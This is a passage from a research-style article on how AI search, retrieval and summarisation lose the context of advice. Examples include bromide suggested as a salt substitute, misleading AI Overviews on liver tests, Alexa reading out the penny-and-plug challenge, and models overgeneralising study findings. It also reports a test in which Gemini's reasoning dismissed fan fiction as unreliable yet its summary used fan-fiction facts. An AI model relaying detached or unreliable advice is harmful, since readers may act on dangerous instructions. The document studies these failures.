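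P(dose is right for this person) = P(C) × 0.99 + P(not C) × 0.05.

If one in five people who ask is in hospital, the protocol's advice is right for only about 24% of those who ask (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.05), even though the protocol is as credible as a source can be. A better protocol wouldn't help much, because raising the 0.99 to 1 adds only 0.2 percentage points.

A mistake can also do more harm to some people than to others. For example, one step in a microwave oven service manual is to discharge the high-voltage capacitor before replacing the faulty part beside it. The capacitor stores electric charge and can hold a dangerous amount even after the oven is unplugged. A trained technician has the right tool and habitually checks that the charge is gone. An untrained owner following the same instruction lacks that habit and may have only a screwdriver.

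The figures below are invented. They assume that a successful repair saves $100 and count a serious injury as a loss of $500,000.

| | Trained technician | Untrained owner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the repair works | 90% | 60% |
| Expected saving | $90 | $60 |
| Chance of serious injury | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected harm | $5 | $500 |
| Expected result | gain of $85 | loss of $440 |

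Both people follow the same correct instruction. Even if the manual were so good that the owner's repair always worked, the expected saving would rise to $100 and the owner would still lose $400 on average. To break even with the manual as it is, the owner would need a risk of injury of about 1 in 8,300. Training might lower the risk that far, but making the manual more accurate about ovens would not.

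An assistant usually doesn't know whether the person asking is trained. If it gives everyone the bare instruction, the average result is positive only when at least 84% of the people who ask are trained. The true share is probably far lower, because technicians already know the step and have little reason to ask.

Now suppose that half of the users are trained technicians, the other half are untrained owners, and the assistant adds that only trained technicians should attempt the repair. The technicians still gain $85 each, and owners who heed the warning neither gain nor lose anything. The average is positive if a little over 80% of the owners heed it, and negative if fewer do. Stating the condition therefore removes most of the harm, but it may not remove enough. In that case, the assistant should ask about training before giving the step.

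This calculation leaves out owners who would find the manual anyway, for whom an answer that explains the danger is better than no answer. The result also depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to an injury, but even at a tenth of that value, the untrained owner would gain only $10 on average, which is little compensation for handling a capacitor.

### The man who replaced his table salt

A case published in a medical journal in August 2025 seems to show what can happen when someone deciding what to eat gets information meant for chemists. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department and said his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating, and after he tried to escape, the hospital held him involuntarily.

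A man's blood test showed far too much chloride, even though he had spent three months avoiding it. He had read about the harm that table salt, or sodium chloride, can do, and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. Having studied nutrition in college, he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt. The hospital's instrument had measured the bromide as chloride. A dedicated test found 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the reference range.

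Bromide is poisonous at such levels and causes an illness called bromism, which was once common. Many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide in the early 20th century, and doctors think it contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions. The FDA eliminated its use between 1975 and 1989. The man recovered over a three-week stay and was still stable two weeks after he left.

What ChatGPT told him is much less certain. Eichenberger and colleagues never saw the conversation and write that they will never know exactly what it contained. They infer from the dates that he used version 3.5 or 4.0. According to their report, he had read that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". The doctors are guessing about those purposes, because they can't tell whether the chatbot mentioned cleaning, whether he mentioned food, or whether he ignored a warning.

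The doctors who reported the case asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what chloride can be replaced with. The reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning. It also didn't include a question about why they wanted to know, whereas they presume a medical professional would have asked. ChatGPT could therefore give such an answer, but the patient may not have received it, because replies vary and depend on what the user has already typed.

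The test reply said that "context matters", which is true but doesn't help a person who doesn't know which context is meant. Adding that bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products but is poisonous as food would have told him what he needed. According to the report, a doctor would have been unlikely to think of bromide at all if a patient had asked for a salt substitute. An expert uses the purpose of the question to decide which facts belong in the answer, and labeling the context of a fact that doesn't belong is second best to leaving it out.

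Nobody can trace the advice to a page, either. ChatGPT 3.5 normally answered from its parameters without searching the web, so if he used that version, there was probably no retrieved document whose context could be lost. The case is therefore better evidence of how a missing condition can harm a reader than of how retrieval loses context. It also involves only one man, who was determined and on an extremely restrictive diet, and Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises headlines for sensationalising a less dramatic report.

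When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, the company pointed to its terms of use, which tell people not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice. That condition applies equally to questions about bromide and porridge, so it can't warn users about either one specifically.

The missing conversation is part of a wider problem. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) argues that when AI guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform and users have no way to report it. Doctors learned of this man's experiment only because he recovered enough to describe it. Nobody knows how many similar answers people have ignored, or followed with milder results.

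### The Guardian's investigation

The evidence is better for answers that were public. In January 2026 the Guardian, a British newspaper, published an investigation of health advice in Google's AI Overviews. One of its examples was the query "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) quotes the newspaper as saying that the overview gave "masses of numbers, little context". The overview also made no allowance for the patient's nationality, sex, ethnicity or age.

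British health charities had recorded the same example months earlier. Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, a May 2025 report not made public until January 2026, notes that the first summary was accurate only for adult men. Three of the summary's references came from the United States and one from India, where standards differ from those in Britain. The report says that results could differ from what counts as normal in the UK "by up to a factor of 10", but doesn't show the basis for that figure.

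A range of normal values is a tool for clinicians. A doctor who looks one up already knows the patient's age and sex, which laboratory ran the test, why it was ordered, and that a normal result doesn't rule out disease. According to the charities, some people with serious liver disease have results within the range, and about 20% of people with results outside it have a completely healthy liver. A patient who compares their result with the range may know none of this. The British Liver Trust (2026), which found the example, feared that such patients would skip their follow-up appointments.

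Google removed the overviews for that query and for one about "liver function tests". The same month, The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* found that "lft reference range", the same query with a doctor's abbreviation, still produced an overview. Google said it was reviewing the new examples. Gizmodo reported that users saw short excerpts from ordinary results in place of the removed overviews. An excerpt can omit the patient's age just as easily, but it at least appears beside the name of a single site.

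In its defence, Google told reporters that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. The charities and Google may both be right about the liver tests. A range for adult men is accurate and may well appear on a good hospital's website, but it can still mislead a woman who reads it, and checking the number against a reputable page would not have revealed the problem.

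Several other examples in the Patient Information Forum report have the same form.

| What the overview said or suggested | For whom or what it holds | Who might misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy causes "redness" of the skin | White patients | Patients with darker skin |
| Mania lasts for a week | The minimum length for a diagnosis | Someone in an episode who waits for it to pass |
| Voice Collective offers help with hearing voices | Young people only | An adult who hears voices |
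| A list of migraine medicines | Countries where they are on sale | British patients who can't get some of them |

The line about mania is perhaps the clearest of these. Psychiatrists generally don't count an episode as mania unless it lasts at least a week. The overview presented this diagnostic rule as a forecast for the patient, with hardly a change of wording.

The most strongly criticized example is harder to classify. The overview told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) reported that experts called this "really dangerous" because many of these patients need such foods to keep up their weight for treatment. Low-fat advice suits plenty of other people, so the model may have taken it from a page for a different audience, or it may simply have got the facts wrong. The charities'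 account doesn't trace the advice to a source, so there is no way to tell which happened.

The charities chose their examples because they were bad, so they don't indicate how often overviews fail. The charities also have a stake in the issue, since half of the organisations at the meeting behind the report had lost web traffic. A later survey cited by the British Liver Trust found that 49% of the Patient Information Forum's members had seen inaccuracies or misinformation in overviews on their own subjects. That suggests the problem extends beyond a few queries, but it doesn't establish how common bad answers are, because a member who had seen only one would count towards the 49%.

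A safer answer about liver tests would have been short. British laboratories normally print their own reference range beside each result, so the overview could have told people to use that range and to keep their follow-up appointment even if every result fell within it.

In November 2026 the charities wrote to the UK's minister for AI asking for safety standards. Liver UK (2026), formerly the British Liver Trust, wants AI health information to be based on trusted British sources, and complains that AI answers don't always make clear where their information comes from. British sources would solve the problems with the American ranges and the unavailable migraine drugs, but they would not have helped with the mania forecast, since British psychiatrists use the one-week threshold too.

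## How retrieval separates advice from its context

An answer based on a hospital's web page can omit a condition that the hospital clearly placed on its advice, because a search system splits the page into pieces and discards some of them.

Take an invented hospital page called "First aid for burns". It begins by telling people to hold the burn under cool running water for 20 minutes. Then comes a heading, "Do not do the following", with a list below it:

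- Put butter, oil or toothpaste on the burn.
- Cool it with ice.
- Burst any blisters.
- Pull off clothing that has stuck to the skin.

Hardly anyone who saw the whole page would misread it.

### Crawling and cutting

A crawler is a program that follows links across the web and downloads each page's code. Other software then extracts the plain text. This step usually removes the hospital's logo and any red crosses beside the forbidden items. It can also pick up words that don't belong to the text. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Featured Snippets Go Wrong, Consider Using data-nosnippet* (2023) describes a Google result box headed "Advertisement", a word the software had found on the page.

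The next program cuts the plain text into chunks, which the system stores and retrieves separately. If it cuts every 100 words, as Lewis and colleagues did with Wikipedia, the 24-word list has about a one in four chance of being split across two chunks. The chance of a cut between the heading and the list is only about 1%. However, many programs cut at paragraph breaks to keep sentences whole, which makes a cut after the heading much more likely.

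If the cut falls there, one chunk ends with the heading and the next begins "Put butter, oil or toothpaste on the burn." The second chunk repeats the hospital's words exactly but reverses its advice, because the only "not" was in the heading. People who write safety pages can prevent this fairly easily by starting each line with "Do not".

Software can go back for a chunk's missing heading if it stored the page's address and the chunk's position, but not if it stored only the words. Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that the amount an AI summary removes matters less than whether anyone can still recover the missing context, and the same is true of chunks.

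### The seizure and the penny

Two well-known products made this kind of error in 2021, when they answered questions by copying a passage from a web page.

Google's featured snippet is a box above the search results that quotes one page. In October 2021, a user reported that the query "had a seizure now what" produced a snippet with dangerous advice. The Verge's *Alexa told a child to do potentially lethal 'challenge'* (2021) explains that the text came from a page's list of what not to do during a seizure. The Verge confirmed the report at the time, and the snippet was gone by late December.

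The other case involved Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 160* dates it to 26 December 2021. A ten-year-old girl asked for a challenge, and Alexa told her to plug a phone charger halfway into the wall and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. According to Infopackets' *Alexa Tells Child to Play With Power Outlet*, the words came from the second paragraph of a news page warning parents about this craze. The girl's mother heard the reply and said her daughter would have ignored it. Amazon called the reply an error and said it had acted swiftly to fix the problem.

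Alexa introduced the challenge with "According to ourcommunitynow.com". This attribution was accurate but didn't help, because a child can't tell from the name of a local news site that the article was a warning.

Both products repeated the description of a dangerous act but omitted the warning. A chunk boundary may have caused this, but neither company explained in these reports how its software chose the passage.

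Google's later improvements didn't address this. In August 2022 the company announced a check on whether the facts in a snippet match those in other top results. Robertson's *Google search will stop telling you when Snoopy assassinated Abe Lincoln* reports that Pandu Nayak, a vice president of search, conceded the check would not have prevented the seizure error. Nayak said that error was about getting the algorithms to "appropriately extract enough of the context". The check would probably fail because good pages about seizures all list much the same things not to do, so a program that compared those lists without their headings would find that they agree.

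The same thing happens to pages that debunk false claims. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, looked at how Google's ordinary results described its recent articles. In 10–15% of searches, the description suggested Full Fact had reached the opposite conclusion, according to *Google Search is vandalising the internet. Here’s how* (2025). The charity calls its survey small. Fact checks are also an unusually hard case, so the rate for ordinary pages is presumably much lower.

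### Matching a question to a passage

Once it has the chunks, the system needs a way to find the right ones. The lists of numbers that it matches are called vectors, and an embedding model produces them so that they represent roughly what a text is about. The system compares the question's vector q with the vector d of each chunk:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|).

The system scores each chunk by the cosine of the angle between the chunk's vector and the query's vector. The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. The system ranks the chunks by score and keeps the top few, perhaps five.

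Embeddings capture the topic of a text well but are much worse at recording who is speaking and why. A clinical guideline and an AI-generated post on the same topic can have similar vectors, as Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) point out in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Negation often changes a vector only slightly, so even a chunk that kept its "do not" would have a vector close to that of the same text without it.

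The detached list closely matches the question "what should I put on a burn" because it contains "put" and "on the burn", while the paragraph about running water contains neither. The ranking may therefore select the list and leave out the chunk that contains the heading and the correct advice, so the model never receives them.

The wording of a question can determine which half of a balanced page the user sees. Search Engine Journal reported that Sarah Presch, a director at the marketing software firm Dragon Metrics, searched Google for "link between coffee and hypertension" and got a snippet about caffeine raising blood pressure. When she searched for "no link between coffee and hypertension", she got a snippet saying that caffeine has no long-term effect. Both snippets came from the same Mayo Clinic article, which presumably explained how the two statements fit together.

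### Data voids

A retriever that passes the top five pages to a model does so however bad those pages are. If a thousand pages discuss a topic and all are equally likely to rank, a single joke among them reaches the model in about one search in 200. If the only pages on the topic are the joke and four serious ones, the joke reaches the model every time. A topic with so few relevant pages is called a data void, and the question about eating rocks is an example.

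People can also fill a void deliberately, or accidentally with a cheap tool. In 2026, reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, were looking into a Texas businessman and found that he had incorporated a company called Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. *How Google And AI Nearly Made A Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026) describes the company's website, which advertised more than 850 employees and six oil storage hubs around the world. The reporters had thought he was struggling to pay for a single project, and they briefly wondered whether they had missed a multinational.

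Google's AI Overview described the company as if the website were accurate. Justin Elliott, who wrote the article, then searched for an award the company claimed to have won, and the overview listed the company among "recent notable recipients". Someone who ran both searches might well have thought the second answer confirmed the first, although the award claim came from the company's own site.

The company's registration was real, but everything on the website appeared fictional. The reporters could find no trace of the executives elsewhere. Other listings gave the Texas phone numbers as those of a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office. Someone had registered the web address that year through a firm whose AI website builder costs $2.99 a month, and the page's code still contained an instruction to request a missing feature "in your next prompt".

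A system that reads only extracted text would miss most of this evidence. The leftover note was in the code, the registration date was in a separate database, and the phone numbers looked suspicious only after someone searched for them. A minimum similarity score would not have helped either, because a company's own website is a nearly perfect match for a question about the company. (The man's lawyer said that his refinery business had no connection with the site, and ProPublica never found out what it was for.)

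Google replied that for uncommon search terms "there might not be high quality information published". That is true, but Google can sometimes detect the shortage. Robertson wrote that by 2022 it was putting a warning above the results when it found nothing reliable, as with a search for how to contact the Illuminati. In the Brownsville case, the overview gave a confident company profile, when Google could have said there that the only description came from the company's website.

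ProPublica compares the case to a stunt by a BBC reporter, who published a made-up article ranking himself as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Google's AI and ChatGPT soon repeated the claim. Probably nobody had written seriously on the subject, so the article had no competition.

### Writing the answer

The system then combines the selected chunks and the user's question into a prompt. The prompt includes the publisher's name, the date and the page title only if a programmer has set the system up to add them. Adding them takes a few words per chunk, though models may not make good use of them.

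When the model then turns the prompt into an answer, it can drop qualifiers even if every earlier step has preserved them. The largest test of this is *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the summaries were of abstracts, 200 in all, from leading science and medical journals, and 600 were of full medical articles. Each model received the complete text, so poor retrieval can't explain the lost qualifiers.

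A conclusion counted as generalised if it described a whole category of people or things without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), stated a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. The table shows the percentage of texts with such a conclusion, for the 100 medical abstracts and some of the models' summaries of them. For the last column, the prompt also included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

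| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse, and across the abstracts it nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. The cause is unknown, but Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively suggest that the instruction may backfire in the same way as telling people not to think of a pink elephant. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, did help. At zero, the odds were 76% lower than at the more usual 0.7.

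The full articles also had summaries written by experts for doctors, which were not significantly more general than the articles themselves. The odds of containing a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'.

In one example, the original text reported that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 milligrams of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. A patient who read only this description would not learn the dose, the 26-week duration, the comparison with a placebo or the lack of effect on body mass index. The word "safe" was also broader than anything in the quoted conclusion.

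Some of the counted cases are less serious. When an abstract reported that coffee "did not result in" more extra heartbeats and ChatGPT wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them, the summary counted as an overgeneralisation, though few readers would be misled. Tense greatly affects the totals. For the four older models, the number of summaries that overgeneralised a given abstract always equals the number that changed the past tense to the present. The study is therefore good evidence that models remove the signs of a specific experiment, but weaker evidence about how often this changes what a reader would do. The models it tested are also old by now.

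More recent work suggests that the problem persists. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. Unsupported claims were the main fault in all three models. Connecting the system to a database of medical research raised its automatic faithfulness score by 0.013, which was statistically significant but probably too small for readers to notice.

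Retrieval can lose more of a finding's qualifiers if it returns the wrong part of a paper. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) tested only one model, on papers from a single publisher's journals, and found that in some fields the model treated the main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion. Abstracts are often the only free part of a paper, so a web search will tend to return the most confident version of the result.

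### Putting the context back

The simplest repair is to store the page's title and publisher with each chunk and include them in the prompt. This works very well for satire, at least in supplying information, because putting "The Onion" before the text about rocks restores nearly everything the cut removed. It would not have helped with the reprint on the geological software firm's site, because the stored publisher would have been the firm.

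Labeling the burns passage with its page title makes matters worse, because "First aid for burns" and the hospital's name would appear above an instruction to put butter on the burn. To be safe, the system must also keep the section heading. Titles can also change. CJR (2026), an American journalism magazine, reported that Google had experimented with using language models to rewrite headlines in its search results. A system that took its titles from those results could store a label that the publisher never wrote.

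A more thorough method is to have a language model read the whole page before indexing and write a short description to go in front of each chunk. For the detached list, it might write, "From a hospital page on burns; these are things people should not do." The description can restore a heading, an intended audience or a warning from another paragraph. The system embeds the description with the chunk, so it also affects the ranking and makes the system more likely to retrieve the list when someone asks what to avoid.

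Having a model label each chunk with its context requires at least one extra piece of generated text per chunk, which adds up over billions of pages. The larger risk is that the model misreads the page. If it labels a deadpan joke "a report on geologists' dietary advice", every later answer that uses the chunk can repeat the mistake, and the label makes it look as if the source was checked. A system that can handle longer prompts may do better to use the chunk only to find the page, then give the answering model the whole section or page. Even that won't supply context that the author never wrote down, such as the photographers' tripods.

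Publishers can also label their own pages. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing web pages to software, has a type called SatiricalArticle. A satirical site can put this label in a page's code, and a search system that looked for it wouldn't have to guess from the style. But the label is voluntary, and a hoaxer has a reason to leave it out. It covers a whole article, so it can't mark one sarcastic comment in a serious thread. Extraction, the first step, also discards the label if it keeps only the visible text.

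Even a carefully used label helps only if someone reads it. Fact-checkers use a label called ClaimReview, which gives the claim and the verdict separately. The charity Full Fact still adds it to its articles, but Google has stopped supporting it. Full Fact wants Google to restore support and blames its absence for the confusion in search results. However, its survey covers only the period after Google's support ended, so it can't show that the results were better before.

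Google does offer markup called data-nosnippet, which keeps part of a page out of its snippets. If the hospital put it around the list of forbidden remedies, snippets would no longer show the list without its heading, but people who ask whether butter is good for burns might not see the hospital's warning in a snippet.

### Ranking by reliability

Another repair changes the order of the results. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon multiply each document's similarity to the question by a reliability prior, a number that they assigned to its type of source:

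score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s),

where s is the source type of document d. Peer-reviewed work gets a prior of 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50, user-generated posts 0.40 and AI-generated text 0.30. They chose these values by judgement and don't claim that they are the best ones.

Here is the method applied to the question about burns, with invented similarities. The hospital is public, so it counts as a government source.

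| Passage | Similarity | Prior | Score | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post recommending toothpaste | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 1 | 4 |
| Hospital's list, without its heading | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 2 | 1 |
| Blog post recommending cool water | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 3 | 3 |
| Hospital's paragraph on running water | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 4 | 2 |

If the system keeps two passages, ranking by similarity gives the model the ones recommending toothpaste and butter. Reranking helps by replacing the forum post with the hospital's correct advice, but it also moves the detached list to first place, because the hospital deserves its high prior. The formula has no term for audience, seriousness or a missing heading, so a medical journal's April Fool article would get 0.95.

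The researchers tested the method with ten questions on 120 health documents, including ten they had written to be misleading. The proportion of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72. Relevance meant only that a document was on the right topic, so the gain implies that the relevant documents in this small collection came mostly from the types with high priors. On the web, however, the most relevant page may well be on a forum.

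The effect on the misleading documents was much smaller. Their share of the top five fell from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 of 50 places to 14. Four questions improved, four stayed the same and two got worse. The conditions were favourable because the system knew that the misleading documents came from users or AI. Anyone who can fake the label escapes the penalty. The researchers describe the results as exploratory, and ten questions are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

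The method fails in a data void. If the fake oil company's website is the only page about the company, multiplying its score by 0.30 still leaves it in first place. A reliability prior can help in this case only if the system also sets a minimum score and gives no answer when no page reaches it.

### Curated collections and the open web

Some developers avoid most of this by searching only a collection that editors have approved. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with open web search before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on whether to resume talks about joining the European Union. They worked with a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the EU. They had Google's Gemini models answer 287 questions twice, once from the service's archive of about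 670 expert articles and once by searching the web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

Reviewers judged that 91.5% of the web answers addressed the question, compared with 48.5% of the archive answers. The archive lacked much of the current debate because the experts had written its articles between 2011 and 2013 and nobody had updated them. Most of the archive answers that failed were statements that the archive didn't have enough information.

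The web answers relied on worse sources. The reviewers flagged at least one cited source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of them, and most of their written objections concerned partisan outlets, opinion pieces and second-hand reports. They flagged a source in only 6% of the archive answers, but that difference overstates the archive's advantage because they could flag its articles only for being out of date.

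Among answers that addressed the question, reviewers considered 87% of those from the archive publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of those from the web. Factual accuracy did not differ significantly. The comparison is rough because the two groups cover different questions.

In a separate run, Einarsson and colleagues found that adding a list of trusted websites to the prompt modestly raised the share of citations to those sites, from 12% to 21%. Other sites may also be good, but a developer who needs certain sources has to restrict the search itself.

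A curated collection such as Wikipedia preserves context mainly by making it uniform across entries. The exception in the Icelandic archive is the date, which varies from answer to answer. A 2012 answer about the state of the accession talks would badly mislead readers in 2026 if nobody mentioned its age.

The web is better for recent events, rare problems and the experience of people editors seldom ask, such as the diabetics who built their own insulin systems. A public service could sensibly search its own collection first and use the web only when that fails, as long as it checks web results more strictly. Whoever selects the collection also decides which views the public sees, and Einarsson and colleagues are wary of giving a public body that power over a contested political question.

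The case for curation is stronger for first aid, since the advice changes slowly and few people want a range of opinions on how to treat burns. But any sensible editor would include the hospital's page in the collection, and the software would still have to keep the page's heading attached to its list.

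## Whether models use what they know about a source

Storing a publisher's name with each chunk helps only if the name changes the model's answer. The sarcasm experiment by Reichman and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that it would, since most of the models they tested did little better with correct sarcasm tags than without them. But a sarcastic passage may be factually correct. A fan-fiction site's web address is a much stronger sign than a sarcasm tag that a number is made up, so it should be easier for a model to use.

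### The SMeL Test

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) tried hints of this kind on ten models in *The SMeL Test* (short for "Synthetic Media Literacy"). They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write documents in the style of seven sources: the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan-fiction site, and an unnamed author of rambling conspiracy theories. The documents described invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so no model could have learned the facts in training. In one pair, an encyclopedia entry gives a disability institute an annual budget of $11 billion, while in the fan-fiction version a woman dropping her mail on the table recalls reading that it was $9.5 billion.

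Every document came with a web address, among irrelevant pages that served as filler. The prompt said that the model could consult the documents but did not have to, and that it should evaluate the sources and discard the less trustworthy ones. Ahdritz and Kleiman then set three tasks:

- Answer a question when the only relevant document is an unreliable one. The right response is "I don't know".
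- Answer a question when a reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures.
- Write a factual summary from a reliable and an unreliable document. The model fails if a fact found only in the unreliable one gets in.

The table gives the percentage of errors with fan fiction as the unreliable source and, for the last two tasks, Britannica as the reliable one.

| Model | Fan fiction alone | Fan fiction contradicts Britannica | Summary from both |
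|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 24.3 | 29.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 99.8 | 14.0 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | 96.7 | 2.3 | 33.5 |
| o3 | 99.8 | 2.8 | 48.7 |

When an encyclopedia and a story gave contradictory figures, all five models were wrong less often than the roughly half expected from picking at random, so they could tell the two kinds of source apart. But when the story was the only source, as in a data void, four of them repeated its figure almost every time.

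Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning models do much better on all three tasks. Their figures support this for contradictions, but less so elsewhere. o3 did no better than GPT-4o when the story stood alone. In the summaries, it did worse than GPT-4o for 11 of the 12 pairs of sources, possibly because it included more detail. Within the Llama and Gemma families, the large models were about as gullible as the small ones.

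All the models could identify the better sources when the researchers asked them directly, but they did not always apply this judgement in their answers. The clearest example is in Gemini's written reasoning. In its plan for one summary, Gemini's reasoning described fan fiction as "creative writing, not a factual source". Gemini then drafted a sentence about grants for local projects, which only the fan fiction mentioned, and named the grant programme in the final summary.

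Some of the errors are less serious than they sound. The researchers also used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, and inserted an invented detail such as the colour of someone's shirt, with a different colour in each. Gemini failed on 24% of these pairs, but in 22% of cases it answered "I don't know". In one example, it didn't say what colour Colin Powell's shirt was, which is a harmless mistake, though it did say that Reuters was the more trustworthy source. GPT-4o's error rate was higher on the real articles than on the synthetic ones (29% against 20%), probably because both articles read like news. If so, the models judged partly by style, not only by the label.

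### Newer models

Every model in the SMeL Test dates from April 2025 or earlier. Later experiments cover newer ones, but they measure slightly different things.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5. They asked each model for a number, such as Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984, then told it what a named news site had said and measured how far its answer moved. The 132 sites varied in popularity and reliability. The more reliable of two sites should usually move the answer further, as most of the 299 American users surveyed agreed, but it did so only about as often as chance would predict. Popularity had about twice as much influence as reliability, though neither had much. Newer and larger models were better at accepting figures close to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable sites.

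This is a harder test than telling Britannica from fan fiction, because all the sources were news sites. Few people would expect a good newspaper to know much more than a bad one about Angolan schools in 1984. Still, the result suggests that a publisher's name alone isn't enough for a model to make fine distinctions between sources.

Stating a source's accuracy as a number in the prompt influences models more than naming the source. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) describes the source of a wrong answer as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma adopted the wrong answer in 1.3% of cases when the stated accuracy was 20% and in 58.6% when it was 90%. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, and GPT-5.4's only from 7.4% to 9.6%. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) also found that models follow a source more often as its stated accuracy rises.

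GPT-5.4's steadiness could be a fault or good judgement. Suppose a model assigns 99% probability to its answer to a four-option question, and a source that is right 90% of the time picks another option. If the remaining probability is spread evenly, the odds in favour of the model's answer over the source's start at 297 to 1. The source is 27 times as likely to pick its option if that option is right (0.9 against 0.1 ÷ 3), so the odds fall to 11 to 1 and the model should keep its answer. If the model had started at 80%, it should switch. Judging which model used the label best would therefore require knowing how confident each one was.

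Some newer models still act on information they have judged unreliable. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash carried out 48% of the requests prompted by false logistics notices that it had rated low in credibility.

### Which sources models prefer

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured the effect of a source more directly. They gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. The model then had to choose option A or B. Because a model may lean towards one option for reasons unrelated to the source, the researchers compared its choice with and without source names:

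SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named).

If naming a government agency as the source of table A and a social media user as the source of table B raises the probability that a model chooses A from 50% to 65%, the source preference (SP) is 15 percentage points in the agency's favour. Schuster and colleagues averaged this over 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts and showed each pair in both orders, since models often favour whatever comes first or last. They also invented the sources, so a model could not draw on the reputation of a real newspaper.

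Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media users. The combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. All the models preferred a fact with any source to one marked as having none. They also leaned towards newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

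This ranking is sensible as a default, though it would probably put the wrong source first on a question about home-built insulin systems.

When asked which source was more credible, the models usually favoured the same source as in their choices, but more strongly. Across 195 comparisons (15 pairs of source types for each of 13 models), the stated preference was significantly stronger and in the same direction in 139, and in the opposite direction in 38. A developer who checks a model's judgement only by asking for credibility ratings will therefore tend to overestimate how much sources affect its answers, and will sometimes get the direction wrong.

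Labels can also sway a model when they are no guide to accuracy. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave three models ten documents per question, only one of which contained the answer, and labelled each document as written by a human or by an AI. When the document with the answer was labelled as human-written and the others as AI-written, 59.9% of Llama 3's citations pointed to the document with the answer. When the labels on the same documents were swapped, 44.8% did. For GPT-4 the figures were 66.1% and 60.3%.

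The answers were right nearly as often either way (79% and 76% for Llama 3), so the label mostly changed which document the models credited. These models are old, but later work has also found a bias towards human authors. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that answers attributed to human experts influence models more than answers attributed to other models. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that a preference for a source sometimes completely overrides the content, and that simple prompts often fail to remove that preference.

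### Repetition

Schuster and colleagues then set the source the models preferred most, a government agency, against the one they preferred least, social media users. The two gave different versions of the fact, in three arrangements.

| How the social media version appeared | Average shift in preference (points) | Version the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
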